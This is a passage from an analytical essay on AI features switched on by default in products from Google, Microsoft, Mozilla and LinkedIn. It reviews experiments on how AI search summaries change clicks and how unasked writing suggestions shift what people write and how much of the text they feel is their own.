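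Microsoft presents these tools as a matter of preference. *Microsoft's search lead unveils a Bing 'kill switch' for Copilot AI answers* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that Jordi Ribas, the company's search chief, acknowledged when the extension came out that not everyone wants AI for everything. The company's November blog post cites research showing that users want to choose whether a session involves AI, but gives no sample size or method. The post also says that letting people turn the answers off "isn't a step back from AI".

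In July, Microsoft also simplified the controls in Teams, its program for video meetings. According to *Microsoft Teams just made it easier to shut down Copilot* (Endicott, 2026), organisers with the right licence can now turn off Copilot, Facilitator (which takes notes during a meeting) and Intelligent Recap (which summarises it afterwards). A participant who doesn't want an AI to summarise what they say must persuade the organiser to turn these features off, and a junior employee may not want to ask.

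Edge has made less progress. In October, Microsoft was testing a switch for AI features that run on the user's own device. In *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge's AI*, Vivek (2026) couldn't establish exactly what the switch turned off. Without knowing that, users can't easily decide whether to use it.

Firefox has the simplest design. Since version 148, released in February 2026, its desktop settings have included a section called AI controls. One switch blocks all of the browser's generative AI features, including any that Mozilla adds later, so users who want none of them only have to opt out once. Users can also block some features and keep others. Mozilla explained in *AI controls are coming to Firefox* that many people had told it they wanted nothing to do with AI, while others wanted useful AI tools.

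Few Firefox users have turned off the browser's AI features. The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it* reports that 1 percent of users blocked all of them and another 3 percent turned off some. Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, Mozilla's chief executive, argued that having the choice mattered more than how many people used it. The Next Web concluded that people wanted the option but didn't want to use it.

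That is one explanation, and it fits the rival view that people keep AI features because they help. But most users may never have opened the AI controls or known they exist. Firefox may also give people little to object to, because a chatbot in a sidebar is easier to ignore than a summary on top of every email. Or the demand for a switch may have come from a vocal group small enough to fit within the 1 percent. Mozilla could narrow this down by counting the people who opened the controls and left everything on, since they saw the choice.

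Firefox's switch for turning off AI is easy to find and removes nothing else, yet about 96 percent of users left every AI feature on. This is evidence against the idea that people keep AI on mainly because companies hide the off switch. The result might not carry over to Gmail, where the AI is harder to ignore and turning it off means giving up more.

### Why companies choose "on"

People rarely look for a feature they have never heard of, so a useful one that is off by default may reach few of the people it would help. Enzor-DeMeo said a related reason for building a privacy tool into Firefox was that clicking a button is easier than opening a separate app. Google argues more specifically that Gemini in Classroom gives pupils a chatbot that draws on their course materials and follows sound teaching practice, which one they found themselves might not do.

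This is a good argument for showing people a feature once, but a weaker one for leaving it on afterwards, because someone who has seen ten summaries already knows the feature exists.

Companies also have reasons to turn features on by default that have less to do with the user. Doing so raises usage figures, which help justify a subscription price and bring product teams closer to any targets they have for active users.

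Data gives companies another incentive to turn features on by default. Google's help page says that when smart features are on, the company may use people's data to improve them, and that aggregated Gmail data helped it develop Smart Compose. When more people have the setting on, the company has more data for the next version. Users may benefit from the improvements too, including those who would have preferred to leave the setting off.

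Critics of Google's schools plan suspect that the company wants to form habits early. Rogelberg cites an internal 2020 presentation on bringing pupils into Google's products: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." A Google spokesperson responded that the documents "mischaracterized our work". The presentation predates Gemini and doesn't show why Google tied AI to Search in 2026, but it shows that someone at the company had considered the commercial value of being a child's first search engine. Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist and former teacher, guessed that Google was trying to "force people to use AI" for business reasons, though he had no inside knowledge of the decision.

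Companies seem to leave AI features off by default when the law, the age of their users or public anger outweighs their interest in increasing use. Google's smart features are off by default in Europe, where the company relies on users' consent as the legal basis for processing their data. Microsoft leaves Copilot off by default for schoolchildren. Google announced its own change for schools after criticism, and Moore (2026), in *Microsoft makes major AI U-turn following user revolt*, attributes the new Teams controls to a backlash from users.

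## Whether being on by default makes people use AI more

Almost all Firefox users leave the browser's AI features on, but people can leave a sidebar chatbot on without ever using it. The second step of the argument is true only if people also use AI more when it is on by default than they would if it were off by default.

The best evidence comes from web search, where Google's AI Overviews appear among the results without users asking for them. In June 2026, Google still had no setting to turn them off, according to *Google Search is sending users to DuckDuckGo to avoid AI search results* (Bonggolto, 2026). An AI Overview had apparently directed people who searched for phrases such as "no AI" to a rival search engine. Researchers who wanted to know how people search without the summaries had to remove them.

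### Hiding the summaries

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) did this with a Chrome extension. They had planned to recruit about 1,500 people but ended up with 1,065, all in the United States. They followed each person's browsing for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 people, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The remaining 295 got AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched.

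Google produced a summary for about 42 percent of searches. On those searches, in Agarwal and Sen's April draft, people who saw the summary averaged 0.38 clicks to outside websites, and people whose summaries were hidden averaged 0.61. In the revised results, they report that a summary reduced these clicks by 39.8 percent and increased searches without a click by 34.5 percent. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no summary, as expected if the summaries caused the difference.

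The effect appeared almost entirely when the summary was at the top of the page, where Google put it more than 80 percent of the time. There, people made 0.32 clicks with the summary and 0.60 without it. When the summary was further down, they made 0.68 with it and 0.69 without it. Google chose the positions, so the difference between positions may partly reflect the kinds of question people asked. Still, the lower summaries were also on by default and made no detectable difference to clicks.

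Clicks are an indirect measure of AI use. People may have clicked less because they read the summary and stopped there, or because the summary, like any large box, pushed the first result down the page. Hiding the summaries added about 0.28 clicks per search among people who had said they were comfortable with AI tools, but only 0.15 among everyone else. This difference favours the first explanation, because comfort with AI should matter less if the summaries merely got in the way.

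People did not seem to miss the summaries. After two weeks, both groups gave Google average ratings of 4.0 or 4.1 out of 5 for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. More than 95 percent of each group had noticed no change or weren't sure.

Reid (2025), writing as head of Google Search in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, said that people were happier with the experience and searching more than ever. Agarwal and Sen found no sign of either, and people who clicked through to a website stayed about as long whether or not they had seen summaries. But their estimate for the number of searches is imprecise. People without summaries made five fewer searches over two weeks than the usual 98, give or take about 17. The five-point rating scale could also easily miss a saving of a few seconds per search, so the equal ratings are only modest evidence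 against the view that people use the summaries because they help.

### What a real default would change

The experiment compared a group that had the summaries with a group that didn't. Neither group could turn them on or off, so it wasn't a comparison of opt-out with opt-in. If the summaries had been available but off by default, some people would have turned them on.

Suppose that 90 of every 100 people would keep summaries that started on, and 30 would turn on summaries that started off. The default would then determine whether 60 of them see summaries. If those 60 respond like the average participant, having summaries on by default would reduce clicks to websites by about 0.14 per search that triggers a summary, or about a quarter. The summaries themselves reduce clicks by 0.23 per search, or nearly 40 percent.

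The true figure depends largely on how many people would opt in. People who don't notice that the summaries have disappeared probably won't look for a setting to restore them, so few might opt in. But the participants didn't know what the extension had removed. People who read a clear description of the feature while setting up their browser might turn it on more often.

### Sending every search to AI Mode

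The people who got AI Mode for every search could bring back the ordinary results page by removing the extension, but they lost a bonus payment if they did so before the two weeks were over. They still dropped out at a much higher rate than the other two groups. Some installed a second extension that adds a short code to each search to make Google show a plain page of web links.

Those who remained made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google as usual. They also rated AI Mode about one point lower on satisfaction, quality and ease. The people who disliked it most had probably left by then, so the average participant's opinion may have been worse. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory for this reason.

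A second field experiment, which Stephanie Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, had similar results with 1,100 participants. Lazuk (2026) summarises it in *Examining New Research*. Removing Google's AI features raised the share of searches that led to a click by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 10 points across all searches in Agarwal and Sen's data. Giving people only AI Mode lowered the share by 18.8 points and reduced their trust, satisfaction and sense of control. It also increased their use of rival search engines by 11.2 points.

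AI Mode replaced the whole results page, which was hard to miss, and many people cared enough to act. The summaries changed what people clicked on but gave them little reason to object. A company that wants people to use conversational search may therefore do better by introducing it in small steps. Google seems to be doing this. *How Google Is Quietly Turning Millions of People Into AI Users* (Chow, 2026) reported in September that Google was making it easier to move from search results to AI conversations. According to *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP*, a blog post from a company that sells search marketing tools, some AI Overviews now expand automatically into longer answers like those in AI Mode.

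### Ordinary browsing

Records of ordinary browsing are consistent with the experiments. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Unlike the volunteers in the experiments, this panel was designed to be as representative of the country as possible. People clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and in 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of the pages with an AI Overview and 16 percent of the others. They clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview only about 1 percent of the time.

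Google tends to produce summaries for questions and long searches. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may need no website, with or without AI. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of each search and for differences between people, and the gaps remained, but they don't claim that the summaries caused the gaps. They collected the results pages in April, after the searches took place, so they will have misclassified some pages where Google had since added or dropped a summary.

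Google's original launch of AI Overviews is a rough test of a change in default, because the summaries became part of ordinary search in the United States in May 2024 but not yet in Europe. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared visits to English Wikipedia, which has many American readers, with visits to the German and French editions. The summaries reduced traffic by about 15 percent, a figure cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Something else that affected only English readers at the time could explain part of the fall. Americans also couldn't turn the feature off, so the launch was closer to a mandate than a default.

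These effects are large, but AI is not the main reason people search without clicking. As much as 68 percent of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to a website, according to an analysis cited in UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, half the searches ended without a click even when the extension hid the summaries.

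### Using AI when it saves no time

If people used AI only when it helped, turning it on by default could do little more than introduce them to it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether people use AI only when it helps, in three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants. The studies used 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, finding the misspelled word in a sentence, or thanking someone for coming to a birthday party.

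In the first study, 498 people did four tasks each and could ask a chatbot for help. They used it on 47 percent of the tasks. A separate group, asked how they would prefer to do the same tasks, chose AI for 33 percent. On the easier versions of the tasks, the figures were 38 and 20 percent. Because one group made the predictions and another did the tasks, the gap shows that people underestimate their use of AI on average, but it doesn't show which individuals do. The people who used AI didn't finish significantly faster, and they reported slightly more mental effort.

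People in the first study could have chosen AI because it suited them better, so in the second study Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to work with or without it. A separate group predicted that AI would save 56 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically significant, and on the easier tasks it made people 10 seconds slower. People accurately predicted how long they would take alone, but they expected AI to be about twice as fast as it was.

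The chatbot was directly below the box where people typed their answers, so it was already available by default in the mildest sense. Yu and colleagues didn't test how many people would use it if they had to open another page. They also counted a single prompt as use, even if someone was only curious or wanted to check an answer. The participants were paid survey takers with little at stake, and someone writing to a friend might think harder about whether to use a chatbot.

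Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, compared with 38 seconds for dealing with the response. A suggestion that appears by itself needs no prompt, so it could save time even on tasks that take longer with a chatbot.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day study of software developers, fits this possibility. Developers took 45 seconds to interpret AI suggestions that appeared unasked and 101 seconds to interpret responses they had requested. But the comparison covers only 83 chat sessions, and developers often made requests to learn something, and those responses would take longer to read. Still, the result suggests that Yu and colleagues' finding of wasted time may not apply to suggestions that people receive without writing a prompt.

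### From default to habit

In their third study, Yu and colleagues tested whether using AI once makes people more likely to use it again. They required some of the 592 participants to do two tasks with AI and others to do two tasks alone. A further group filled in a personality questionnaire instead. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI.

Participants who had been required to use AI chose it for 44.5 percent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had worked alone. Those who had worked alone used it about as often as those who had filled in the questionnaire, so the difference came from using AI rather than from practice at working without it. Participants who had used AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, even though those who chose AI took about seven seconds longer on average.

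A default could start the same process. Like the participants in this study, someone whose email program begins to summarise messages after an update did not choose their first use of AI. If the summaries make AI seem faster than it is, the person may start using it elsewhere, for example by asking a chatbot to write a two-line reply. Turning off the summaries would not necessarily end that habit.

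It is less clear that a brief exposure could have a lasting effect. If a person's choice depended only on whether they used AI for the previous task, a gap of 17 percentage points on one task would shrink to about 3 points on the next and almost vanish on the one after. Yu and colleagues found an effect on both of the later tasks, so the influence probably lasts longer than that, but they measured only two. They acknowledge that the effect may be simple inertia within a single session. Unlike their experiment, a default can renew the exposure every day.

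A default summary also requires less of the user than the study did. Participants had to write a prompt, the same behaviour they later repeated. Reading a summary may make people more willing to read the next one without making them more likely to ask for a draft.

People can also have good reason to keep using something they have tried. In an experiment reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) paid Google users to try Microsoft's Bing. The users came to think better of Bing, and many preferred to keep using it. They had apparently underestimated it, whereas Yu and colleagues' participants overestimated AI. If a default leads someone to use AI more, the increase alone doesn't show whether they now overestimate AI or had underestimated it before.

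### Tools that people leave unused

LinkedIn offers its members AI suggestions for improving a post before they publish it. In June 2025 its chief executive, Ryan Roslansky, said that the tool was "not as popular as I thought it would be". He explained that a LinkedIn profile acts as a public CV, so members who get caught posting AI text could damage their reputation and their chances of finding work (Shibu, 2025, *LinkedIn’s AI Writing Tool Isn’t as ‘Popular’ as the CEO Thought*).

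This is good evidence that offering a tool to a huge number of people doesn't mean they will use it. It is weaker evidence about why, since Roslansky gave no usage figures and members might have disliked the suggestions. Members also have to accept the tool's help before it writes anything, so its failure doesn't show what would happen if LinkedIn filled the box with a draft.

If Roslansky is right, defaults should affect what people read more than what they publish, because readers may recognise a post that AI wrote, but nobody can tell that a colleague read a summary instead of a report. Private messages probably fall in between, and Roslansky uses Microsoft's Copilot to help write emails to his boss.

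Unsolicited help can also put people off. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) reports two experiments, with 761 and 571 participants, in which people imagined situations at work. In the first, they pictured themselves preparing a client presentation. Some read that they had asked ChatGPT or a colleague for help, and others that the help had arrived unasked. The unrequested help made people feel more threatened, apparently because it implied that they couldn't manage alone. They were also less willing to accept it or to use AI in future. In the second experiment, it made no significant difference whether the AI offered to help or went ahead without asking.

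The reactions people imagine having may not last through months of real use, when a pop-up becomes familiar and a deadline is close. Developers who used a working product in the five-day study were mostly positive, and 66 percent of them thought the suggestions they hadn't asked for helped them finish tasks faster. But people who take pride in a skill, and so have the most skill to lose, may well refuse help with it.

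People who have access to an AI tool may not use it much. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, researchers gave some customer service agents an AI assistant and recorded how often they followed its suggestions. The usage rate averaged about 22 percent across chats, but it varied widely between agents and rose during the experiment. Agents followed suggestions completely about three times as often as they followed them in part. An employer that counted everyone with access as a user would greatly overstate how much of the work AI was doing, though an early measurement could understate later use because the rate was rising.

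### The missing trial

Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly turns an AI feature on for some users and off for others, then lets both groups change the setting. The closest experiments vary something else. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), for example, 11 teaching assistants saw AI feedback drafts after grading homework and could ignore them. The experiment varied which pieces of homework came with a draft, not whether the feature started on.

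Allcott and colleagues tested the effect of defaults on search engine use. Many Google users whose default they changed to Bing never changed it back. The researchers reported in ProMarket that 40 percent of those told to adopt Bing temporarily kept it permanently, and that 44 percent of those who kept it had forgotten to switch back. So about 18 percent of everyone who switched kept Bing because they forgot. But Bing's share barely rose when the researchers made people choose between the two, so most people evidently preferred Google when they thought about it, even though a large minority used Bing for as long as it was the default.

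Defaults might have a smaller effect on the use of AI features than on the choice of search engine. Bing and Google do the same job, so people lose little by staying with the wrong one. People who search the web also have to use a search engine, but they can ignore an AI summary.

The second step is therefore very likely true of AI text that appears unasked in a prominent place. Most people will see the text if it is on by default, many would never look for it if it were off, and the search experiments show that seeing it changes what people do. The step is much less certain for tools that wait for a request, such as LinkedIn's, because people still have to decide to use them, even if the default can make them easier to find.

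Google could reduce the uncertainty without running a new experiment. Gmail's smart features are off by default in Britain and on by default in the United States, so the company could compare how many people in each country have them on and how often they use the drafting tool. Other differences between the countries would make the comparison less reliable, but a very small gap would make it unlikely that the default has a large effect.

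## Authorship: who writes when the AI suggests

A search summary changes what people read, but a suggested sentence or reply can be sent under the user's name. The third step of the argument is that using these suggestions moves authorship from the person to the AI. This is hard to assess as a single claim because a writer can give up one part of authorship and keep the others.

### Four parts of authorship

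Authors originate a text, control its wording and answer for it. Most also feel that it is their own, which researchers call psychological ownership. This feeling needs separate treatment because people may feel that a text is theirs when they contributed little to it, or feel detached from one they mostly wrote.

The table applies the four parts to five cases. The entries on feeling are guesses about a typical writer.

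| Case | Ideas | Words | Feels like one's own | Name and responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | Writer | Writer | Yes | Writer |
| Accepted sentence completion | Writer or AI | AI, with the writer's approval | Usually | Writer |
| Edited AI draft | Depends on the instruction | Both | Partly | Writer |
| Unedited AI reply | AI | AI | Probably not much | Writer |
| Speech by a human ghostwriter | Speaker, ghostwriter or both | Mostly ghostwriter | Varies | Speaker |

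An accepted completion may only save typing, or it may supply part of the writer's argument. If someone types "I look forward to" and accepts "hearing from you", the AI has saved a few keystrokes on a phrase the writer had already chosen. But the AI has supplied the reason if someone types "Social media is harmful because" and accepts the rest. Both completions take one keystroke to accept, so they look the same in a count of accepted suggestions.

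When someone edits an AI draft, how much of the result is their own work depends largely on the instruction they gave. A tenant who lists six broken things in the flat and asks for a letter to the landlord has supplied the ideas. A tenant who types only "complain to my landlord" leaves the AI to guess what is wrong, and may end up editing complaints they would never have made. Someone who sends a suggested reply unedited contributes only the decision to send it.

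People already accept some separation between these parts in ghostwriting. A president is still answerable for a speech that a speechwriter wrote, and few listeners feel cheated, because they know that politicians employ speechwriters. But the president asked for the speech and normally discussed what it should say. When Gmail suggests a reply unasked, the user has given no instructions, and the recipient may not know that AI wrote it.

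### What people ask writing assistants to do

Most figures on AI writing come from chatbots, which produce text only when someone asks. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations up to July 2025. Writing was one of the three most common topics overall and the most common at work, where it accounted for 40 percent of messages in June 2025, according to figures from the study reported in National Review. In about two-thirds of all writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to change text they supplied, and in the rest they asked for new text.

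Most people who ask for help with writing already have something written, but "changing" a text covers very different requests. A critique leaves the words to the writer, while a translation replaces all of them and keeps the ideas. The text may also be someone else's work, such as a colleague's report pasted in for a summary. The balance between changing text and creating it may have shifted since 2025. OpenAI (2026) lists content creation among the fastest-growing workplace tasks on ChatGPT in the first quarter of 2026.

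Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sorts conversations by whether the user works on a task with Claude or hands it over. In November 2025, users worked with Claude in 52 percent of conversations in its chat product and handed the task over in 45 percent. These figures cover all kinds of tasks, not only writing.

Anthropic (2026) reported that in its chat products, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while in Claude Code, a tool made for programmers, the median session that produced a blog post had a single human prompt. Across all tasks, Claude also decided more for itself in Claude Code, by 0.37 points on a five-point scale. The gap was still 0.26 points within one family of models, so Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

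This is some evidence that the design of a tool affects how much people delegate. But people who want to delegate a whole article may choose Claude Code for that reason. The number of rounds is also a poor measure of authorship, because a single prompt can contain a complete argument, and 12 of the 13 rounds might only ask for a better title.

These figures cover only AI use that people requested. They leave out the completions and ready-made replies that appear in email programs and word processors, which people can accept without opening a chatbot. Studies of published text don't fill this gap. Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, notes that researchers have screened millions of scientific manuscripts for signs of AI assistance. Such screening can suggest that an author used AI, but it can't show whether the author asked for the text or accepted a suggestion that appeared unasked.

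### From producing ideas to evaluating them

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of suggestions that writers didn't ask for. The researchers asked 19 people in the United States and Britain to write a short opinion on how social media affects society. Whenever a participant stopped typing for about two seconds, an assistant based on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, suggested more text at the cursor. The researchers had told the assistant to take one side so that its influence would be easier to see. Right after writing, each participant watched a replay of the session and explained what they had been thinking when each suggestion appeared.

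In standard theories of writing, people search their memory for something to say, put it into words and then review it. The participants began this way. One, for example, thought of friends made during the pandemic. When they paused, a suggestion appeared. One of them said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Bhat and colleagues call this attention capture. A writer may pause because they are stuck or because they are thinking, and the assistant interrupts in both cases.

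Most participants then decided whether to keep the suggestion by asking themselves whether they agreed with it, which is much easier than working out what they thought about social media. Several saw nothing wrong with sentences they would not have written themselves, so they accepted them. One explained, "For me, suggestions are more like a default." Another read the suggestions in full for the first four sentences, came to trust them, and then began accepting them without reading to the end.

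Participants personalized the accepted text by shortening it, changing words or adding examples from their lives. One participant, unsure that social media's benefits outweighed its harms, deleted "overall" from a sentence calling it good for society but kept the rest. These edits usually preserved the suggested idea. Rejected suggestions also influenced the writing, because some participants rebutted them and so took up topics the AI had introduced.

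Three of the 19 participants found the assistant a constant intrusion. One of them, a trained writer, tried to type fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing. Most participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit anything, but they couldn't control which ideas the assistant suggested.

Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment on the same question, in which 462 people wrote without AI, 423 with an assistant that favoured social media and 406 with one that criticised it. People with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Reading the suggestions took up much of the time they saved on typing. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds per session. Given how long people without AI paused, suggestions would have been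 on screen for only 72 seconds in their sessions.

The suggestions also affected what people wrote about. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6 percent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 percent of the text in its users' essays. Across all topics, when a topic's share of the suggestions was 10 percentage points higher, its share of the essays was about 6.4 points higher. When Bhat and colleagues counted only the words people typed themselves, the difference was 2.4 points.

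Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied people's odds of writing about it by about 4, or by 1.65 counting only text they typed themselves. If 20 percent of people would mention loneliness without any suggestion, about 50 percent would mention it after seeing a suggestion on that topic, or 29 percent counting only self-typed text.

These multiples probably overstate the effect. The assistant continued whatever was on the page, so someone who had already mentioned loneliness was more likely to get a suggestion about it. Comparing the groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about harms and people with the favourable one wrote more about benefits, a difference that the writers' own interests can't easily explain.

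The size of the effect in ordinary software is uncertain, because commercial assistants aren't usually instructed to argue one side and the participants were paid to write on a topic they hadn't chosen. Even a neutral assistant would have to suggest some reasons rather than others, though. Earlier experiments found that biased suggestions can also shift writers' opinions, a separate effect from changing what they write.

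### Using a suggestion without copying it

When people borrow an idea, their wording may show little sign of it. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and complete two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analytical task and an outline for the creative task.

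Two texts about the same story will share some words by chance, so Welzel and Vincent also compared the suggestion with answers from people who had never seen it. On the analytical task, an answer and the suggestion shared 12.8 percent of their combined distinct words when the writer had seen the suggestion, and 10.4 percent when the writer hadn't. On the creative task, the figures were 8.7 and 8.2 percent, too close to show any effect.

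Yet 37 of the 47 participants said they had used the suggestion, and more than half of those 37 were doing the creative task. They mentioned taking direction from it about twice as often as taking wording. Of the 47, 28 said they would have answered differently without it.

The study was small, and Welzel and Vincent treat it as exploratory. The form of the suggestion also varied with the task, so complete answers might not affect wording more than outlines do if people used both for the same task. Participants could only guess what they would have written otherwise. Still, a teacher or employer who checks for copied wording could easily miss a suggestion that supplied the whole plan of an essay.

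### Feeling that a text is one's own

Writers who can change every word of a text may still not feel that it is their own. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) measured this feeling in 176 people with university degrees. Each participant wrote a business email without AI, a project proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI writing coach called Emma. The AI offered help only on request, at most one sentence at a time. After each task, participants answered four questions about how much they felt ownership of the text, responsibility for it, and a personal and emotional connection to it.

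On a seven-point scale, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. About 30 percent of the assisted text came from the AI. Participants rated the assisted tasks about 0.9 points easier on a similar scale. Raters judged the quality broadly similar, though slightly lower for the proposal.

Each kind of help came with a different task, so the task might explain some of the gap. People may care less about a project proposal than about an email. This explanation is less convincing for the cover letter, since a text about oneself should feel more personal than an email about a software partnership.

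A second comparison avoids the problem. Half the participants, chosen at random, supplied a sample of their writing, and the AI imitated its style. Their sense of ownership was 0.43 points higher than the other half's, even though they took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI. Supplying the sample may have made them feel more involved, but the result suggests that people's sense of ownership depends on whether the text sounds like them as well as on who wrote it.

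Gmail's suggested replies imitate the user's style, which could make people more willing to accept them and less likely to feel that anything is missing. If so, users couldn't rely on their sense of authorship to notice that the AI was doing more of the writing.

Earlier researchers described a "ghostwriter" effect, in which the writer feels that the system is the real author. Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence that people regain some sense of ownership when they have to write longer prompts. In their own experiment, people felt less ownership even though they asked for every suggestion, so AI suggestions can reduce ownership even when they aren't on by default. Nobody in the experiment received unasked suggestions, so the results don't show whether those would reduce ownership further.

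How much a one-point drop in ownership matters depends on the text. Few people need to feel an emotional connection to an email about software integration, and many would happily give up that connection to save effort. They might want to keep it when writing a wedding speech.

### Sounding alike

When many people accept suggestions from the same few systems, their writing may become more similar. The early evidence came largely from predictive text. In studies that Bhat and colleagues review, suggestions made writing more predictable and sentences shorter, and increased the use of standard phrases. Suggestions with a positive slant made the writing more positive. A 2025 study by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha found that AI suggestions pushed writing towards Western styles and reduced cultural nuance.

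Newer results are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues read their participants' cover letters and found that suggestions made without a writing sample to imitate repeatedly used phrases such as "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset", some of which were more boastful than the surrounding text. Suggestions based on a writing sample stayed closer to the writer's own tone. These are examples rather than a measurement, and cover letters were full of stock phrases long before AI.

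People can also become more alike in what they write about. In the sessions that Bhat and colleagues analysed, people with an assistant covered a narrower range of topics than people without one. Much of this was predictable, since each assistant favoured one side and kept suggesting the same few points. Fourie suggests that AI drafts could similarly help each scholar while leading the field to study fewer questions, but acknowledges that nobody has tested this directly.

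Defaults could strengthen both effects by showing the same system's suggestions to people who would never have asked for them. People who leave settings alone are also unlikely to supply a writing sample, so they would get the standard phrasing unless the company personalises it automatically.

### Credit by default

In April 2026, Microsoft turned on by default a VS Code setting that adds Copilot as a co-author in commit messages. A commit is a saved set of changes to code, and its message describes the changes and can name their authors. According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, Microsoft introduced the setting in March with "off" as the default, and a product manager proposed a new default the following month. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* dates the switch from "off" to "all" to 16 April.

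Under the new default, VS Code was supposed to credit Copilot whenever it had contributed to a change, even if it had only completed a line. But VS Code also credited Copilot for work done without it, including work by programmers who had disabled the AI features. heise's *WTF* reports that some users deleted the credit by hand but found it back in the message after publishing.

Dmitriy Vasyura, who had approved the change, apologised. He attributed the change to "a desire to support functionality that some customers expect of VS Code", in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*. Microsoft set the default back to "off" in version 1.119.

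The false credits were a bug, and Microsoft could have fixed them while leaving the setting on. But with the setting on by default, even accurate credits publicly disclosed how programmers worked without their having chosen to disclose it. An employer who forbids AI tools might act on such a disclosure, which is presumably the fear behind Windows Central's headline.

Turning the credit off by default causes the opposite error. If Copilot writes most of a program, the record will still list only the human unless that person changes the setting. Most people probably won't, for the same reasons they keep other defaults. A company that needs to know which of its code came from AI would learn little from a label that programmers have to turn on themselves.

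A more selective rule would make the credit more informative. The "all" setting gave Copilot the same credit for completing one line as for writing a whole program. When heise tested version 1.118, it found a narrower default that Microsoft says limits the credit to help from a chatbot or an AI agent. That is closer to how people credit human helpers, since a proofreader who makes one small correction isn't usually listed as a co-author.

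These settings don't change who is accountable. If the code fails, the programmer or the employer has to deal with it, whether or not the commit message mentions Copilot.

### Whether writing is thinking

Letting AI choose the wording might matter little if the ideas remain the writer's own. The economist Fourie argues that people can often delegate prose without delegating thought, because what they call writing combines several tasks, including putting settled content into grammatical sentences and making a vague idea explicit for the first time.

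A researcher who reads English fluently may need three hours to write a page that a native speaker writes in one. AI can remove most of that extra work without changing the evidence or the argument. Fourie expects such researchers to gain the most from AI.

Cheaper drafting can even improve an argument by letting the author try more versions of it:

number of versions = total hours ÷ (hours to draft one + hours to check one).

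In Fourie's example, an author has 40 hours, and each version takes seven hours to draft and one to check, so the author can try five versions. If AI cuts drafting to one hour, the author can try 20. Even if drafting took no time, checking would limit the author to 40 versions.

The calculation depends on the versions differing in substance, but drafts from one AI model tend to resemble each other. Word processors are a discouraging precedent, because research cited by Fourie found that they led writers to revise more often but that a larger share of the revisions left the meaning unchanged.

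Critics reply that writing is part of working out what one thinks. The economist Deirdre McCloskey argued in 1985 that authors discover the details of an argument by writing it out, and often find a flaw in its foundations. Someone might feel sure that a price rise hurt sales until they try to write that down and notice that sales fell before the price rose. An author who starts from a fluent AI draft could easily miss the mistake, because the sentence already reads well.

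Fourie accepts that writing helps to form ideas and tries to quantify that benefit. In this model, the value of a piece of work is the quality of the text plus a weight multiplied by the author's later judgment. If handing the first draft to an AI improves a report by 3 points but lowers the author's later judgment by 2, delegation is worthwhile only when the weight is below 1.5. An editor considering a single submission might set the weight near zero, but a university teaching first-year students should not.

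The two sides therefore agree on more than their slogans suggest. Fourie concedes that composing and judging are hardest to separate in an original argument from unsettled evidence, and easiest in a routine description of a method. Most everyday writing falls in between. An email confirming a meeting takes almost no thought, but a message telling a friend why one will miss their wedding may take a lot.

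They also recommend nearly the same practice: writing one's own account first, then getting help with it. Most of the writing requests in the ChatGPT data fit this order reasonably well, because the user arrives with a text. Unasked suggestions often reverse it. The assistant in *Reactive Writers* offered suggestions after the writer had thought for two seconds, and a suggested reply is ready before the user has begun to compose one. Fourie's defence of delegation therefore applies much better to a translation tool or a requested edit than to AI text that appears by default.

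The order matters partly because a writer who starts with a blank page and makes no effort has nothing to send, while one who starts with an AI draft already has something plausible. Improving that draft takes effort now for a benefit that comes later. Fourie predicts that people will stop too soon, even by their own standards, but describes the prediction as untested for scholars. Stopping early isn't always a mistake, since already having a good draft is a sensible reason to spend less time looking for a better one.

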